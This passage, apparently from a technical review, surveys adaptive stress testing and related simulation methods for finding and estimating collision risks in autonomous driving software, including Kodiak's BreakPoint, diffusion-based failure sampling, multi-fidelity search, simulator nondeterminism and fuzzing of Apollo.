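The logarithms can exceed zero because they come from probability densities. The combined method caused collisions as reliably as the learner, and its collisions were much more believable. But its most likely collision was no more likely than the one ordinary tree search found. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a tester who wants many collisions to compare, as the Allstate project did, but much less so for one who wants only the most likely collision.

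### Three drivers and one risk score

The project compared three driving models. The IDM and the Princeton model set a car's speed by simple rules for following traffic. The third used model predictive control, which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Moss and colleagues regarded this third model as the closest to how automated cars drive. They did not tune it, and its acceleration had no limit.

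The team measured the severity of a collision by the closing speed at impact. From the collisions that AST found, they calculated the mean severity, the worst severity and two measures borrowed from finance. Value at risk is the severity that only a chosen share of collisions exceeds, such as the worst 20%. Conditional value at risk is the average severity within that share. Three further measures describe how easily AST found collisions: the share of runs with a collision, how early the first collision came, and the likelihood of the most likely collision. The team plotted all seven values around a circle and used the enclosed area as the measure of overall risk.

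| Average over six scenes | IDM | Princeton | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search runs with a collision | 87.7% | 71.6% | 33.1% |
| Mean closing speed (no unit given) | 1.05 | 0.93 | 2.46 |
| Worst closing speed | 1.52 | 1.30 | 5.60 |
| Risk area, search measures weighted tenfold | 74.3 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| Risk area, equal weights | 13.2 | 10.1 | 22.9 |

The predictive controller crashed least often of the three models but hit hardest. It collided in only 1.5% of search runs at the crossing and in 91% at the crosswalk, where its closing speed was almost three times that of the other two. It is therefore the safest under one set of weights and the most dangerous under the other. Moss and colleagues give this as a reason to let the user set the weights. The single risk figure cannot show which model is safest until someone decides how to weigh frequent minor collisions against rare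 severe ones.

The area also depends on the order of the measures around the circle, because two high values side by side enclose more space than the same two values far apart. Rearranging the plot could change the scores even if the driving stayed the same.

None of these numbers is a crash rate. At the crossing, the IDM car collided in 99.3% of runs under the full search, compared with 0.54% under random errors. The closing speeds are biased too, because they come from the collisions the search favoured, which may be gentler or harder than those random errors would cause.

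### Kodiak's BreakPoint

Kodiak, a US developer of self-driving trucks, now uses a related method on a commercial system. In *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, Smith describes the company's simulation tool, BreakPoint, which injects errors that vary over time into the signals passing between parts of the driving software. The tool adjusts these errors to try to cause a collision, and Kodiak then estimates the risk of each failure it finds. In *Kodiak advances autonomous driving safety validation with two new AI tools*, the trade journalist Awan (2026) covered the tool in June and attributed the results to the company.

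The method Smith describes has the same main parts as adaptive stress testing (a simulator, errors over time and a search for collisions), though Smith does not use that name. Smith also does not name an algorithm or a disturbance model, so it is unclear whether BreakPoint searches for the most likely failure or only estimates the likelihood after finding one.

Smith gives an example from Kodiak's industrial operations, where the perception software could misjudge the speed of a stalled vehicle on the road. If the software took a stopped vehicle to be moving away at 5 m/s, a planner looking three seconds ahead would predict its position 15 m too far on. Smith reports that BreakPoint found the problem in minutes, that Kodiak has addressed it, and that it would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to produce the situation once.

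A working fleet would encounter a situation that arises once in 50,000 miles fairly often. Kodiak's customers had logged about 58,000 hours of driverless work in the Permian Basin, an American oil region, by the end of September, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). If the trucks averaged only 10 mph, they would have encountered the situation about a dozen times. Not every occurrence would end in a collision, and Smith gives no figure for how many would.

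### Why the likeliest failure does not measure risk

An AST search returns one sequence of disturbances and its likelihood. Suppose the most likely failure in a scene has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and there are a thousand other ways to crash, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸. AST reports only the first, although the others have a combined probability of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times higher. If an engineer repairs the fault that AST found, the total probability of a crash falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, a reduction of only 9%.

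In their survey, Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected share of failures when sequences come from the disturbance model. With *p*(*x*) for the probability of a whole sequence *x*, this is:

*P*(failure) = sum of *p*(*x*) over every sequence *x* that ends in a failure

With continuous disturbances, such as position errors in metres, the sum becomes an integral and *p*(*x*) is a density, so any single sequence has zero probability. A failure with a high density can still be very improbable if the slightest change to the errors prevents the crash. A failure with a lower density can add more to the risk if many similar sequences also end in a crash.

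The collisions that Sadeghi and colleagues found show why the risk is hard to estimate. Most ranked in the 95th to 99th percentile for likelihood under the model of the detector's usual errors, so the errors that caused them look like ordinary output. Yet no collision occurred in 100 random draws per scene. Small random changes to the errors also soon removed most of the collisions, which suggests that each occupies a small region of the space of possible errors. But there may be very many such regions. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability of collision is above or below a given safety limit. The random draws don't resolve this either, because zero collisions in 100 draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 3%.

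### Estimating the total probability

Random simulation gives a reliable estimate of risk if there are enough runs, but rare failures can require a very large number. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* tested an IDM car at a four-way intersection. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the tested car, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ per run. With that many failures, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 6% either way. Simulating all four versions of the scene took three weeks on a computer cluster, even with a very simple simulator.

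Importance sampling needs fewer runs than sampling directly from the disturbance model. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure by its probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the test distribution. Suppose a sensor fault has a probability of 0.001, but the tester makes it happen in half of all runs. Each resulting failure counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 400 of 1,000 runs end in a collision because of the fault, the estimated probability of such a collision is 400 × 0.002/1,000, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ per run.

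This correction cannot account for failures that the search never produces. A solver that has converged on one kind of collision may assign almost no probability to the others, which usually makes the estimate too low. Ordinary AST runs are therefore a poor basis for importance sampling, even when they contain many collisions.

Splitting methods don't require choosing a new distribution in advance. They run a batch of simulations, keep the 10% that came closest to a failure, make varied copies of those and repeat. If it takes five rounds to reach failures, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. These methods tend to work poorly when a run involves hundreds of separate disturbances.

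Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combined this gradual approach with a diffusion model. The aim is to generate failures in the same proportions in which they would really occur. Their method works as follows:

1. It trains the model on random disturbance sequences, each labelled with how close it came to a failure.
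2. It asks the model for new sequences that come closer than a current threshold.
3. It simulates them and tightens the threshold to match the best of them, the closest half in most of the tests.
4. It retrains the model on every sequence so far that meets the threshold, and repeats until the threshold reaches actual failure.

Estimating the risk differs from finding the most likely failure, as a small example shows. Two numbers vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure occurs if the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. The failures therefore lie in two equally likely corners. A search for the most likely failure can settle at the edge of one corner and miss the other, which accounts for half of the total failure probability.

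The team tested a rule-based car that drives straight through an intersection while another vehicle turns into its lane. In each run, they used 96 numbers to introduce errors into the other vehicle's measured position and velocity. The team estimated a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ from six million random simulations. They trained the diffusion model on 100,000 runs, a number in which random errors would have produced about 20 failures. The model matched the true failures better than AST did with the same number of runs.

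The gap was widest on two problems outside driving. The table shows coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by.

| Problem | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | Diffusion | 67% | 0.88 |
| | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | Diffusion | 69% | 0.98 |
| | AST | 41% | 0.002 |

In the landing problem, AST caused failures more reliably but represented almost none of their variety, as expected from its objective. The intersection was a milder test of whether a method captures variety, because Delecki and colleagues found only one cluster of disturbances there.

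Even a perfect sample of failures doesn't show how often failures happen. It might show that 70% of collisions follow a late-detected turn, but the same sample would be consistent with a total failure probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. To estimate that probability, the tester still needs random runs or an importance-sampling correction, which requires the probability that the diffusion model assigns to each sequence.

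The estimates from all these methods also depend on the assumed noise. In the four-way intersection study, the team set the noise level so that failures would be frequent enough to study. As printed, the typical position error is 2.6 units in a simulator whose lanes are 0.04 units wide. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing search methods, but not for estimating a real car's risk.

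### Exposure, collision likelihood and severity

A failure probability for one scene is only part of a risk estimate. According to Smith, Kodiak assesses the risk of each scenario using three factors: how often a truck encounters it, how likely a collision is in each encounter, and how severe that collision would be. Kodiak took the general approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, from the aerospace and nuclear industries.

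An invented example shows how risk depends on the frequency of encounters, the chance of a collision in each one, and the harm a collision does. Suppose a truck meets a stalled vehicle once every 10,000 miles and hits it in one of 100,000 encounters, or once per billion miles. Suppose it also meets a merging car every 10 miles and collides with it in one of ten million encounters, or once per 100 million miles. Merging then causes ten times as many collisions, although each encounter is a hundred times less likely to end in one. If hitting a stalled vehicle does twenty times as much harm as hitting a merging car, stalled vehicles pose the larger risk overall.

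AST contributes most to the middle factor, by showing which kinds of collision are possible and which errors lead to them. It does not measure exposure, which can dominate the result. In the four-way intersection study, a vehicle from the opposite road led to a failure in 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ of random runs, about 520 times the rate for a vehicle from the tested car's own road. If vehicles came equally often from all four roads, those from the opposite road would account for 87% of the failures.

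The same imbalance can mislead a method that learns from failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one diffusion model for all four directions and found that the model missed failures from some of them. It then trained a separate model for each direction. A tester who does this has to combine the results for each direction using real traffic counts.

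Kodiak also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, using Bayesian statistics, which update an initial estimate as evidence comes in. Smith explains that missing evidence counts against the truck, so a scenario with few tests keeps a high estimated risk until Kodiak tests it further. Kodiak uses the results in its safety case, which Kodiak (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system can operate safely in a given environment. The company compares its estimated collision rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions, but neither account gives the rates, so outsiders cannot check how much BreakPoint's findings changed them.

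## Carrying failures from a simple simulator to a detailed one

Most AST searches for cars have used low-fidelity simulators, which simplify the physics and the sensors so that each time step takes little computing time. A high-fidelity simulator models both in detail and usually runs the real driving software, so a collision there is better evidence of a fault in the car. But it is slow, and AST needs many steps. In 2018, DRL took 800,000 steps to train on a scenario with one pedestrian at a crosswalk. In a later test, the industrial simulator NVIDIA DriveSim took roughly nine seconds per step. At that rate, the same training would take about 83 days.

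*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) proposes doing most of the search in a low-fidelity simulator and then adapting the collision it finds to the high-fidelity one. Replaying the same disturbances is often not enough, because the car may brake slightly earlier in the high-fidelity simulator and miss the pedestrian. The method therefore uses the replayed run as a starting point for further training.

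### Training backwards from a known collision

The method uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed in 2018 to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from one recorded game. Koren and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. An ordinary DRL search finds a collision in the low-fidelity simulator.
2. The high-fidelity simulator replays the disturbances from that run, whether or not they still cause a collision.
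3. Training starts ten steps before the end of the replayed run. A neural network chooses the disturbances from there, so at first it only has to learn how to cause a collision within ten steps.
4. Whenever a batch of training runs contains a collision, the starting point moves four steps earlier. The network already knows how to finish from the later point, so it has little new to learn.
5. If a set number of training rounds brings no collision, the starting point moves earlier anyway. After five such moves in a row, the search rejects the original collision as spurious, meaning that it came from the inaccuracy of the simple simulator.
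6. Training ends when the network can cause a collision from the start of the scene.

In the original algorithm, the starting point moves earlier only after the network has matched the score of the recorded game. Koren and colleagues move it after any collision. They also let it move several times without one, because the end of the replayed run may be too unlike any real failure, and an earlier start gives the network more time to steer the scene towards a collision. The network samples its disturbances at random during training, so it can depart from the replayed run and find a more likely collision nearby.

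Early training runs last only ten steps instead of fifty, so it takes little computation to reject many spurious failures. Most of this benefit disappears if the simulator cannot restore a saved state and has to replay the scene up to the starting point before every run.

### Four controlled comparisons

Koren and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of simulators that differed in one known way. In three of the four pairs, the "high-fidelity" simulator was the simple crosswalk simulator from the earlier work, and the low-fidelity one was a cruder version of it:

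- *Time step.* The cruder version takes ten steps of 0.5 seconds instead of fifty steps of 0.1 seconds. The replay repeats each disturbance five times.
- *Rounded state.* The cruder version rounds every number that describes the scene to one decimal place, as a stand-in for less accurate physics.
- *Tracker off.* The car in the cruder version reacts directly to each noisy measurement, without a tracker to smooth it.

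For the fourth pair, the ordinary crosswalk simulator became the low-fidelity simulator. The detailed simulator added a LiDAR with 30 beams and a dynamic occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and uses successive readings to estimate whether an object occupies each cell and how that object is moving. The solver controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and one error value, which the simulator added to the distance reading of every beam that hit an object. The two simulators had different kinds of sensor noise, so the replay kept only the pedestrian's movements and set the noise to zero.

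The table gives the number of simulator steps each search took to find a collision. In the last column, the backward algorithm started with the network from the low-fidelity search instead of a new one.

| Difference between simulators | Low-fidelity steps | Direct high-fidelity search | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, reused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
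| Rounded state | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker off | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| LiDAR and occupancy grid | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The backward algorithm needed fewer high-fidelity steps in every case, and the reduction was largest with a new network in the case where the simulators differed most. Each method has only one step count per case, but the first three direct searches were in effect three runs of the same search on the same simulator, and their step counts differ by less than 5%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain reductions of more than half.

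Reusing the network looks even better, but in other trials the reused network found no collision where a new one did. Koren and colleagues suspect that it had settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the reused network first and starting again with a new one if it fails. In the LiDAR case, the two simulators took different numbers of disturbances, so the old network did not fit the new problem.

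The backward algorithm also found collisions with better rewards than direct search did in all four cases, but these collisions were still very unlikely. In the first three cases, the total rewards ranged from −730 to −820 over runs of at most fifty steps, or about −15 or worse per step. If these are log-probabilities under the 2018 disturbance model, the typical disturbance had a Mahalanobis distance of about 6, compared with 2.4 for a random draw.

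The starting positions help to explain this. The pedestrian starts 1.9 m from the middle of the lane, moving at 1.0 m/s, and the car starts 55 m away. A pedestrian walking normally enters the car's "in the road" band after 0.4 seconds, when the car is still about 50 m away and can easily stop. A collision therefore requires strange behaviour or large sensor errors. The experiment measured how soon each search found a collision, not whether it would eventually find the most likely one.

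In the LiDAR case, gaps between the sensor's beams may have made collisions easier. If the 30 beams are evenly spaced over the 180-degree field of view, neighbouring beams are nearly 5 m apart at 45 m, the car's starting distance. A pedestrian could walk between two beams for much of the car's approach without appearing in the grid.

### How slow the detailed simulator must be

The method replaces steps in the detailed simulator with steps in the simple one, which take less computation, but it can require more steps overall. In the time-step case with a new network, the two stages took a total of 45,360 steps, slightly more than the direct search's 44,800. With the tracker off, they took 130,600, almost three times as many as the direct search.

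Whether the method saves time depends on how much longer a high-fidelity step takes than a low-fidelity one. The break-even ratio is the number of low-fidelity steps divided by the number of high-fidelity steps saved. With the tracker off and a new network, for example, the method runs 112,000 low-fidelity steps to avoid 26,200 high-fidelity ones, so it saves time only if a high-fidelity step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one.

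| Difference between simulators | Break-even ratio, new network | Break-even ratio, reused network |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rounded state | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Tracker off | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| LiDAR and occupancy grid | 0.8 | Not possible |

Real simulator pairs do not always differ that much in speed. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared low-fidelity and high-fidelity tests of two research driving systems and found the simple simulator only 1.8 to 4 times faster. The driving software ran in both simulators and presumably took up part of the run time in each. At those speed ratios, the tracker case with a new network would have been slower than searching directly.

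### The run on NVIDIA DriveSim

The fifth case used DriveSim, NVIDIA's high-fidelity simulator, which combines accurate vehicle dynamics with rendered images for the perception software. The low-fidelity search in the usual crosswalk simulator took 265,450 steps. The backward algorithm then found a collision in DriveSim after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds a step.

Steps in the simple simulator add little to the running time here. Even at a hundredth of a second each, all 265,450 would take about 44 minutes. At DriveSim's pace, a direct search that needed 44,800 steps, as in the time-step case, would take about 110 hours, and one that needed 135,000 would take about two weeks. These direct-search times are projections, because Koren and colleagues did not run a direct search on DriveSim.

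The driver in that test was still the modified IDM, which does not respond to people at the kerb. The run therefore showed that AST can work with an industrial simulator using a tolerable amount of computation, but it did not test industrial driving software. A complete driving stack could make each step slower and the failures harder to find.

### Failures that the simple simulator misses

Any method that starts from low-fidelity failures is biased towards failures that both simulators share. Koren and colleagues hope that most high-fidelity failures also occur in low fidelity, but they acknowledge that some may have no close counterpart there. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure. The same bias could make an estimate of the total probability of failure far too low.

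Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator to measure how often the two agree. They tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware stack, drove in scenes with a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in, while the FrenetiX planner drove on a highway. For FrenetiX, stopping more than 2 m from its goal or coming within half a metre of another vehicle counted as a failure.

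The simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Almost all of these shared results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, about one in 23 failed in both for Autoware Mini, and about one in 14 for FrenetiX.

Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed real failures more often than it produced spurious ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Either way, it reproduced at most about a quarter of the detailed simulator's failures. This is a serious problem for simple replay, but less so for the backward algorithm, which needs only a similar failure nearby. However, nobody has measured how often one exists for a complete driving stack.

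A more detailed simulator also does not widen the range of scenes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, point out that searches such as AST vary the parameters of a scene chosen in advance. If the scene is a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the search will never find a fault that appears only in work zones. They used language models to turn US crash reports into new scenes, including some with work zones. The driver they tested was also an IDM policy, in the lightweight simulator MetaDrive.

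### Choosing a simulator for each test

Koren and colleagues finish searching in the simple simulator before they begin searching in the detailed one. Other methods switch between simulators during the search, so a result from the detailed simulator can influence what the search tries next.

Sorokin and colleagues' SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios that ran in both simulators. The classifier uses a scenario's starting values, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, to predict whether the two simulators will produce the same verdict. If it predicts agreement with enough confidence, the scenario runs in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios to produce the next batch.

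The table shows the average number of failures per search within a fixed time. It includes only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Test | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, vehicle cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, averaged over the three tests, and its searches used 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. The time limit did not include confirming the failures afterwards or collecting the training data, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

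The comparison by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that using two simulators contributed more to the gain than the classifier did, although they attribute the gain to the classifier. With FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that picked the simulator at random. The random version must therefore have found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

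The method also misses some failures. The team sampled scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% failed with FrenetiX. A pass in the simple simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier predicts that the simulators will agree.

Several other methods use Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how close each untried scenario would come to a failure and uses the estimates to choose the next test. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) also lets the algorithm choose the simulator. This method found failures about as well as a search with one simulator, using much less computation. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) extends it to three levels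 of fidelity, choosing among them based on how much the simulators' results differ and how much computation each run takes.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing (2026) apply the idea to driving software in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing*. They say a full-fidelity run of such software often takes minutes, if not hours. Much like the time-step case of Koren and colleagues, their method adjusts settings such as the frame rate within one simulator, so scenes don't have to be rebuilt in a second one.

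The reinforcement learning algorithm in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) can also switch between simulators. It starts in the one that needs the least computation and learns a model of how the scene responds to disturbances. It changes simulators according to how often it has sampled the relevant situations, and it lowers the reward for sequences it has already learned well.

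SimFusion chooses the three to eleven numbers that define a scenario, whereas AST chooses new disturbances at every step, often several hundred numbers per run. A classifier for AST would therefore have to predict from a whole sequence of disturbances whether two simulators will agree, which is probably much harder. Unlike AST, SimFusion ranks scenarios only by how dangerous they are, not by how likely they are.

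### Whether the same disturbances cause the same crash

AST assumes that the same starting scene and disturbances always produce the same run. The simple crosswalk simulator can satisfy this assumption, but many detailed simulators use game engines, which prioritize smooth graphics over exact repetition.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested CARLA, a simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. They repeated each of six scenes 1,000 times with fixed instructions for every vehicle and pedestrian. They also varied the load on the computer's processors by running other programs alongside the simulator. The table gives the standard deviation of a road user's position across the repeats, at the moment in the run when it was largest.

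| Scene | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The largest differences came after a collision, and they do not affect AST's search because AST ends the run when a collision occurs. The effect of computer load is more relevant. Under a heavy load, the computer can carry out tasks in a different order or fit in fewer physics updates, and a tester who wants quick results has good reason to run it at full capacity.

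Occasional deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but three differed by more than about 10 cm. A tester who ran 100 repeats would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

Differences of a few centimetres can grow once driving software reacts to them. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with an end-to-end neural network driving the car. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. At one junction, the car sometimes passed safely, sometimes became stuck facing another car and sometimes hit it.

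Part of this variation came from faulty measurement. In the least consistent scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. In MetaDrive, all 200 scenarios gave identical results in ten runs, down to the path of every vehicle. MetaDrive had a different driver and simpler scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator. Still, the results suggest that replay is most dependable in fast simulators, where it is least necessary because the search can be run again quickly.

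Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the driving software and the simulator both affect whether a test gives the same result each time. They ran each test ten times and counted those that passed in some runs and failed in others. Most set-ups required the vehicle to stay in lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects and reach the destination.

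| Simulator and driver | Minutes per run | Changed verdict on distance to vehicles | Highest rate for any requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 | 7% | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 5.6 | 6% | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 12 | 4% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 2 | 74% | 74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1 | Not tested | 1% |

The team found more failures when they repeated tests. When they ran 1,000 random tests of Pylot once each, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 of them. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, the number rose to 66. A search that tries each sequence of disturbances once can therefore discard a sequence that would cause a collision on the next attempt.

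Discarding every inconsistent test would not be a good solution. Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 such tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in otherwise normal driving, which could point to real faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead gives more weight to a result when two simulators agree on it. This method would filter out many spurious failures, but also real ones that only one simulator can reproduce.

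### Replaying crashes of a full stack

A complete driving stack also introduces variation between runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated 658 simulated collisions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source stack, nine times each. Between 85.7% and 90.9% of the collisions recurred in each round, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine.

If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about a third would have recurred nine times in a row. Most of the collisions must therefore be stable, while a minority depend on chance. In one scenario, Apollo cut in front of a waiting vehicle and hit it in four of 20 runs, but stopped safely behind it in the other 16.

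The cause was small delays in the messages between Apollo's modules, which run separately. The planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but these delays change which message it has received when it begins its next calculation. Fixing the simulator's random seed does not control them.

Such variation affects the solvers differently. Tree search identifies a state by the disturbances that led to it, so it would treat different scenes as one state and average their results. The backward algorithm is more tolerant, since its original form allows training to begin from slightly altered states to add variety. But in Koren and colleagues' version, one collision in a batch is enough to move the starting point, so a lucky run could advance training on the basis of a failure that rarely recurs.

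AST would also report too high a likelihood for such a failure, because its figure covers only the disturbances that the solver chose. If a sequence leads to a collision in 4 of 20 replays, the collision is about a fifth as likely as the sequence. A tester can estimate this fraction by replaying the final result. At DriveSim's pace, ten replays of a fifty-step run would take about 75 minutes, compared with ten hours for the search.

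Huai and colleagues replay only the planner, not the whole stack. They record the messages between modules during the original run, work out which ones the planner used for each decision, and give it those inputs again. This reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions in every repeat, and it cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. An engineer can use this method to check whether a new version of the planner still makes the same mistake, but not whether the repaired car would then avoid the collision, because the recorded inputs do not change in response to the new plan.

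## Tests of complete driving stacks in simulation and on the track

Most published AST searches for pedestrian and multi-lane collisions test simple driving formulas. Even the run on the industrial simulator DriveSim used a modified IDM as the driver. Such a formula has only a few rules that can fail, and researchers often know its weakness before they start. A complete stack has several modules and far more code, so a search may find unexpected faults. But each run takes minutes, so there is time for far fewer attempts.

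Warner and colleagues have used AST on commercial truck software, and Kodiak's BreakPoint also searches for errors that make a commercial system crash. Most published searches of complete stacks use open-source software such as Apollo and Autoware, and most of them don't account for how likely a failure is.

### Adaptive stress testing on Apollo

Li, Li and colleagues tested AST directly on Apollo in *AV-FUZZER* (2020), as a baseline for their own tool. AV-Fuzzer is a genetic algorithm that chooses when the surrounding vehicles speed up, slow down or change lanes. It keeps the manoeuvres that leave Apollo the smallest safety margin, then combines and alters them. The margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs for a comfortable stop. After a near miss, the tool runs small variations of the same scenario. When it stops making progress, it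 restarts with manoeuvres unlike any it has already used.

The team ran Apollo 3.5 on a freeway and a city street in LGSVL, a detailed simulator. Each search had ten hours per road, and the team later extended the total to 200 hours.

| Search | Violations on the freeway, 10 hours | Violations on the city street, 10 hours | Types found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| AST | 3 | 2 | 2 |
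| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

AST did better than random testing but clearly worse than AV-Fuzzer, which found all five failure types in the first 20 hours. AST had little chance to learn in the short searches. At 3.6 minutes per run, ten hours allow about 170 runs, whereas the 2018 crosswalk network trained on at least 8,000. The longer searches are stronger evidence against AST, which still found only two types in about 3,300 runs. But AST looks for the most likely failure and tends to repeat it, while AV-Fuzzer restarts to find different ones.

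AV-Fuzzer does not account for how likely its scenarios are, and it can set another vehicle's target speed as high as 41 m/s (148 km/h). Li, Li and colleagues adapted their AST baseline from Lee and colleagues' code, but they don't say whether it kept the reward for likely disturbances. The experiment therefore compares how quickly the methods find crashes but not how believable those crashes are.

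The two types that AST found both involve another vehicle cutting in. In the first, a vehicle overtakes Apollo, moves in close ahead and slows down. In the second, a slow vehicle drifts into Apollo's lane. In one case of the second type, Apollo estimated the vehicle's speed as zero when it was 4.56 m/s, and did not predict that it would enter the lane.

Only AV-Fuzzer found the other three:

- Apollo planned a long curve around two slow vehicles and kept to it after one of them sped up. It ended up driving between two lanes and hit the other vehicle.
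- Apollo mistook two vehicles side by side for a single vehicle in the next lane, and hit the one in its own lane.
- The vehicle ahead crashed into a stationary one and stopped dead. Apollo began braking 7.3 m away at 41 km/h, when it needed 8.75 m.

The team considers Apollo at fault in all of these crashes, but a later analysis of 192 AV-Fuzzer accidents attributed most of them to the other vehicles.

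*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that builds tests from near misses. Foresee takes a CARLA run without a crash, finds the moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path, and cuts out a short scene around each. It then replaces the nearest road user with a different model or changes its steering. Across end-to-end and modular systems, this exposed 129% more failures than choosing the moments at random. Foresee has no probability model. It is meant to make small changes, but it draws the steering angle at random from the full range that CARLA accepts.

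### Planning faults without a collision

A search that counts only collisions can miss many of a planner's faults. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) also counted cases where Apollo 7.0 got stuck, failed to reach its destination or failed to make an emergency stop. They read Apollo's code to find out how its planner switches between situations, such as following a lane and stopping at a sign. They combined 30 of these switches with different manoeuvres by one other vehicle, then used a genetic algorithm to vary the manoeuvres.

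In 20,635 tests of Apollo, the team found 520 hazardous behaviours (2.5%), which they traced to 15 root causes. The search did not account for how likely each scenario was, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often Apollo fails on a road. By the team's counts, at least 407 of the 520 cases (78%) involved no collision.

One fault arose because Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. The map gave a lane width of 3.5 m, which set the limit at 3.8 m, but the measured distance between the centres was 3.88 m. Apollo rejected the lane change without notifying the driver and could not reach its destination.

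Another fault left the car stuck at a stop sign. Apollo stops by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, which only its stop-sign routine can remove. If the car had to recalculate its route after its front had crossed the stop line, Apollo switched to its lane-following routine and the car waited at the wall indefinitely. An AST search could find this fault if it counted a long unexplained stop as a failure, but rewarding collisions would not guide the search toward it.

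Two of the collisions were with a stopped vehicle. In the one Kim and colleagues describe, Apollo detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 m and needed about 6.5 m to stop at full braking, but its path optimiser prioritised comfort and prevented full braking. The team patched four of the 15 faults, and those problems disappeared with no apparent side effects.

### Tracing a crash to one module

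Reading the code and internal messages of a stack takes a lot of work. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, automated part of it for Pylot, an open-source stack that they ran in CARLA. Their tool records the output of four modules and checks each one during a short period before the collision:

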